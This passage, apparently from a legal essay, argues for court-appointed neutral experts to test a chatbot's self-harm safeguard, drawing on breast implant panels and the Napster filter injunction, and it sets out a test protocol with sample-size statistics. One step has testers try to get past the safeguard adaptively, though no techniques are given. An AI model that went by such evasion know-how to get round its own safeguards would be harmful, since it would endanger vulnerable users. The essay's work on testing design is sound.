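In Oregon, Judge Robert Jones had to rule on 25 motions to exclude the women's experts. At the women's request, he gave his advisers written questions and let the lawyers question them about their reports, which removed much of the secrecy that makes advisers risky. Three of the four advisers found little scientific support for the women's experts. The fourth, an epidemiologist, thought the women's epidemiologists had generally used sound methods, but Jones excluded their testimony on other grounds.

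Judge Sam Pointer, who managed the national breast implant litigation, wanted videotaped testimony that any trial court could use. He asked his panel whether the research showed that implants caused disease, and whether reasonable scientists might disagree with its answer. In November 1998 the panel reported that the evidence did not support a link. The women's lawyers then found that one panellist had asked a manufacturer to help pay for an unrelated conference. They said such contacts had compromised the panel's independence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Breast Implant Panel Accused of Conflict*. Pointer found no bias and kept the report, but he let the lawyers cross-examine the panellist about the request and conceded that his instructions should have been more detailed.

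Both panels probably got the science right, since later independent reviews agreed with them. But by March 2001 nobody had finished editing the national panel's videos, and many of the cases had settled. Panel members thought firmer deadlines would have cut the work to a year. They spent much of their time reading, because the parties had sent them more than 35 feet of documents. An expert who tests a chatbot would have less to read, and Hooper and colleagues note that one expert is enough for many cases.

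### Napster

The closest American example of a judge supervising a software safeguard is the case against Napster, a service that let people copy music from one another's computers. Napster's servers held no songs, only an index of the files users were offering at that moment. Record companies sued it in 1999. In February 2001, a federal appeals court held that the companies had to notify Napster of their works and files containing them, and that Napster then had to police its index.

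On 5 March 2001, Judge Marilyn Hall Patel of the US District Court for the Northern District of California issued an injunction in *Metallica v. Napster, Inc*. It required the copyright owners to supply each work's title, its artist or composer, and at least one file name found on Napster. Napster then had three business days to block the work. Both sides had to look for variant spellings, and Napster had to report to the court on its compliance.

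In its first compliance report, Napster (2001) described a filter that checked the name of every file as its owner logged on. One stage looked for an artist and title together, and the other for known file names. Napster admitted that some files would get through because users could name them anything. Users added numbers to words, as in "All2 Along2 the2 Watchtower2", or used foreign letters, and another company offered a program that turned file names into pig Latin. According to HITS Daily Double's *RIAA Smokes Napster Filter*, the record industry complained that users could also get round the filter by searching for the artist or the title alone. By 3 April, when Napster (2001) filed its third report, it had agreed to pay $750,000 for six months' use of a database of misspellings and had about 30% of its staff looking for variants.

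The filter also blocked lawful music. Its block on Metallica's "Enter Sandman" also caught Pat Boone's version and live recordings that the band allowed fans to share. Metallica also claimed songs by the Rolling Stones in its notices. The injunction gave users no way to object.

The record companies and Napster measured the filter in ways that made it look either useless or nearly perfect. The companies reported finding more than 70% of their works by searching for the artist and title. In the Los Angeles Times' *Napster Compliance Under Fire*, an industry official said that all the works were still available. Napster replied that, after its latest changes, such searches found nothing and the average user was sharing less than half as many songs as before. The 70% was the share of works with at least one copy available, not the share of files that the filter missed. Napster reported its result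 after it had seen how the companies searched, and blocking lawful music would also have reduced the number of songs shared.

That spring Patel appointed a technical expert, A.J. "Nick" Nichols, to examine Napster's system and evaluate how well it could prevent infringement, according to Pinsent Masons' *Napster ordered not to restart services*. *Judge orders Napster to stay offline* (Hansen and Bowman, 2001) reported that she called the company's efforts "disgraceful" at a hearing on 10 April. In late June Napster switched to a filter that recognised the sound of a recording, so users could no longer evade it by renaming files. Almost all the music disappeared, and the average user was soon sharing one file. Napster then turned off file transfers to repair its database.

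On 11 July, Napster told Patel that its new filter was 99.4% effective, according to Stereophile's *Last Gasp for Napster?*. *Judge orders Napster off-line* (Harris, 2001) reports that she replied that Napster had to block 100% of unauthorised songs or stay offline. Napster's lawyer also cited an error rate of 0.02%, because industry monitors had found only 174 copyrighted titles among 950,000 files. The two figures would agree if the filter had missed 174 out of about 29,000 forbidden files, but the press reports don't give the number of forbidden files. The 0.02% probably counts harmless files in the denominator, as the government's expert did when he underestimated how much a library filter missed.

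The appeals court put Patel's order on hold a week later, according to Pollstar's *Napster Can Go Back Online*. But Napster was still offline in March 2002, when the court upheld both the injunction and the shutdown. The court's opinion in *A&M Records v. Napster* (Beezer, 2002) quoted Patel's demand that "The standard is, to get it down to zero." Napster called this a new zero-tolerance rule. The appeals court answered that the standard covered only works for which the owners had given proper notice, and that Napster had to do "everything feasible" to block those.

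Napster also argued that Patel had handed her job to the technical adviser. The appeals court disagreed because the adviser had never independently issued findings of fact or law. That made the arrangement lawful but left outsiders with little neutral evidence to examine. The court's ruling does not describe any test or give a miss rate or false alarm rate, although the order kept a whole service shut.

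A zero-failure standard made some sense for Napster because copyright owners had supplied a list of songs, and anyone could check whether a listed song was available. A court could use a similar standard for known child abuse images, but not for conversations with suicidal teenagers, which nobody can list in advance. For those conversations, the judge has to set a tolerable failure rate. The judge would do better to have the actual rate measured by an expert appointed under Rule 706, whose findings both sides can challenge, than by a private adviser.

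### A protocol for testing a chatbot

In the teenager's case, the judge could appoint one neutral expert to run the old chatbot at its original threshold of 0.9 and at the 0.8 that the parents say would have been safer. Her order might set out these steps:

1. The developer freezes the model, hidden instructions, filters and settings that served the boy's account. The neutral expert runs some of his messages through the copy and checks that the filter gives the scores in the original logs.
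2. The parties agree in writing what counts as a harmful reply, with examples of borderline ones, and how to count an inconclusive result. The judge decides whatever they can't agree on before anyone runs a test.
3. The neutral expert draws the test conversations from a larger pool. Each side may contribute to the pool, along with clinicians and, under a protective order, real logs. Neither side learns which conversations the expert has chosen until the runs are over. The test includes harmless conversations, to measure false alarms.
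4. The expert's software records every run at both thresholds, including crashes and timeouts, and nobody may discard one.
5. Two clinicians grade each conversation without knowing which threshold produced it or what the other decided. A third settles disagreements, and the report gives their number.
6. Skilled testers then get a fixed period, perhaps 40 hours each, to try to get past the safeguard by changing their approach. They log every attempt, and the expert reports their results separately.
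7. Both sides receive the full results on the same day. The totals go into the public record, while the court seals the boy's messages and any prompts that could help someone obtain dangerous answers.

Keeping the test items hidden from both sides prevents the developer from tuning the copy to the test and stops the parents from choosing only conversations that fail. Both sides' experts must be able to examine the items afterwards. Otherwise, the court would have to take the neutral expert's word, as courts once did with hair examiners.

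The protocol can't make scripted users react to what the chatbot writes, as a real teenager would. If the expert replays a conversation at a stricter threshold, it stops being realistic once the chatbot answers differently. The expert can report whether the safeguard would have activated at that point, but not how the boy would have replied.

### How many conversations

If the judge wants to know with 95% confidence that the chatbot fails in fewer than 1% of such conversations, the expert needs 299 independent trials with no failures. If one failure occurs, 473 trials are necessary. The parties should choose between these plans before the test, because even a good safeguard can fail the shorter one by bad luck:

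| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance of passing if the true failure rate is 0.1% | Chance of passing if it is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 39% |

A chatbot that fails in 0.5% of conversations meets the standard, yet it would fail the shortest test nearly four times out of five. A developer that trusts its product should therefore ask for a longer test at the outset. It must not extend a planned 299-trial test to 473 trials after seeing one failure. With that second chance, a safeguard with a true failure rate of 1% would pass about 7.6% of the time, instead of 5%.

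Each trial must be a separately written conversation, and the figures apply to one group of users at a time. To make the same claim about teenagers writing in English and about teenagers writing in Spanish, the expert needs at least 299 trials for each group.

### Who could run the test

Universities have statisticians and clinicians whose salaries don't depend on the developer's goodwill, but AI companies fund academic research, supply computing power and hire graduates. The breast implant judges found it hard to recruit toxicologists without ties to the manufacturers, and Pointer's selection panel spent about half its time on conflicts of interest. An AI expert should disclose shares, grants, free computing credits and employment discussions, including those of any assistants, and update the disclosure until the case ends.

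Private testing organisations such as FAR.AI already have the skills to attack safeguards, and could probably start sooner. Their independence is more doubtful if they need the developers' contracts or permission for future work. A court could reduce the pressure to please developers by setting the fee and having the parties pay it through the court, whatever the result. It should also ask whether the organisation has ever tested conversations about self-harm, because experience testing safeguards on weapons or hacking is only partly relevant.

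Government institutes have technical staff and some experience working inside developers' systems. But Britain's AISI has no duty to help an American court, and it relies on developers' cooperation for much of its access. Its closest American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, belongs to the Commerce Department, whose employees generally need permission to testify in private lawsuits. Rule 706 also requires the expert's consent, so a judge can't appoint either institute without its agreement. The institutes could more easily publish test methods for a court-appointed expert to use.

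A new Illinois law may increase the supply of auditors. From 2028, it will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Courts could then choose from more people who know how to examine a developer's records. But an auditor whom the developer pays every year would be a poor choice of neutral expert in a suit against that developer.

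### Checks after the judgment

In a damages case, the court needs only a single test of a past version. If the judge also orders the developer to keep its failure rate below 1%, she needs to know about every later version, because a new model, a changed instruction or a different threshold could undo the safeguard the day after it passes a test. An update can also make a safeguard block too much, as happened when Napster's sound-based filter removed almost everything.

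The order could require the developer to report every change that might affect the safeguard, and to let the neutral expert run a new hidden test before any major change reaches users. For minor changes, it may be enough for reviewers to grade a random sample of live conversations each month. A special master could handle disputes, because Rule 53 allows courts to appoint one for matters after trial as well as before it.

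Frequent testing produces some failures by chance. If the developer releases 50 updates a year and each must pass 299 trials without a failure, a safeguard with a true failure rate of 0.1% would fail about 13 of the 50 tests. If each test instead had 473 trials and allowed one failure, it would fail about four. A failed test should therefore lead to a larger test with new conversations, on terms already fixed in the order, rather than an immediate fine. The developer might have to keep the old version running in the meantime.

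The order should also end on a set date or once the developer meets a condition, such as two years of passing results, so that the court doesn't supervise a chatbot indefinitely. Patel's injunction at least specified what Napster had to block and how fast. An order to "maintain effective safeguards" wouldn't specify what a developer had to do or how a judge should measure compliance.

### Cost, delay and judges as regulators

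The cost of a court-supervised test is mostly labor. If two clinicians each spend half an hour on each of 473 conversations, at the $200 an hour that Pointer's experts received, the grading costs about $95,000. Today's rates would be higher, and the second threshold, the harmless conversations and the adaptive testing would add much more. One family could not easily pay half of that, but the judge can make the developer pay a larger share. In a coordinated proceeding, the cost per case falls quickly. The Oregon panel cost about $1,100 per case, and the national panel cost about $78, even with its lawyers.

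Delay is a more serious objection when the plaintiff wants an injunction. A three-year inquiry like Pointer's would finish long after the developer had replaced the chatbot. A test with a fixed protocol should take weeks or a few months once the expert has access, but finding the expert and arguing over the protocol could take longer than the test. In a suit for damages, delay does less harm to the evidence because the frozen version will not change, but the family still has to wait.

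Critics can also object that a judge who sets failure rates and approves updates has become a regulator, without a regulator's staff or any duty to consult the public. In the Napster hearings, Patel decided what millions of users could share, including musicians who wanted people to copy their songs. A judge who hears only from one boy's parents and one company may overlook the nurse or novelist whom a stricter filter would block. Texas has requested a court-appointed expert to approve each new OpenAI model, which would make a court much more like a regulator than testing one safeguard would.

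The objection has little force against measuring what an old chatbot did, since courts routinely decide disputed facts about past events, but it is much stronger against an open-ended injunction. A judge can partly answer it by limiting the order to the harm that the plaintiffs proved, hearing from users whom the change would affect, and requiring the expert to report false alarms as well as misses. If a legislature or an agency later sets a standard for the same safeguard, the judge can modify the order to match it.
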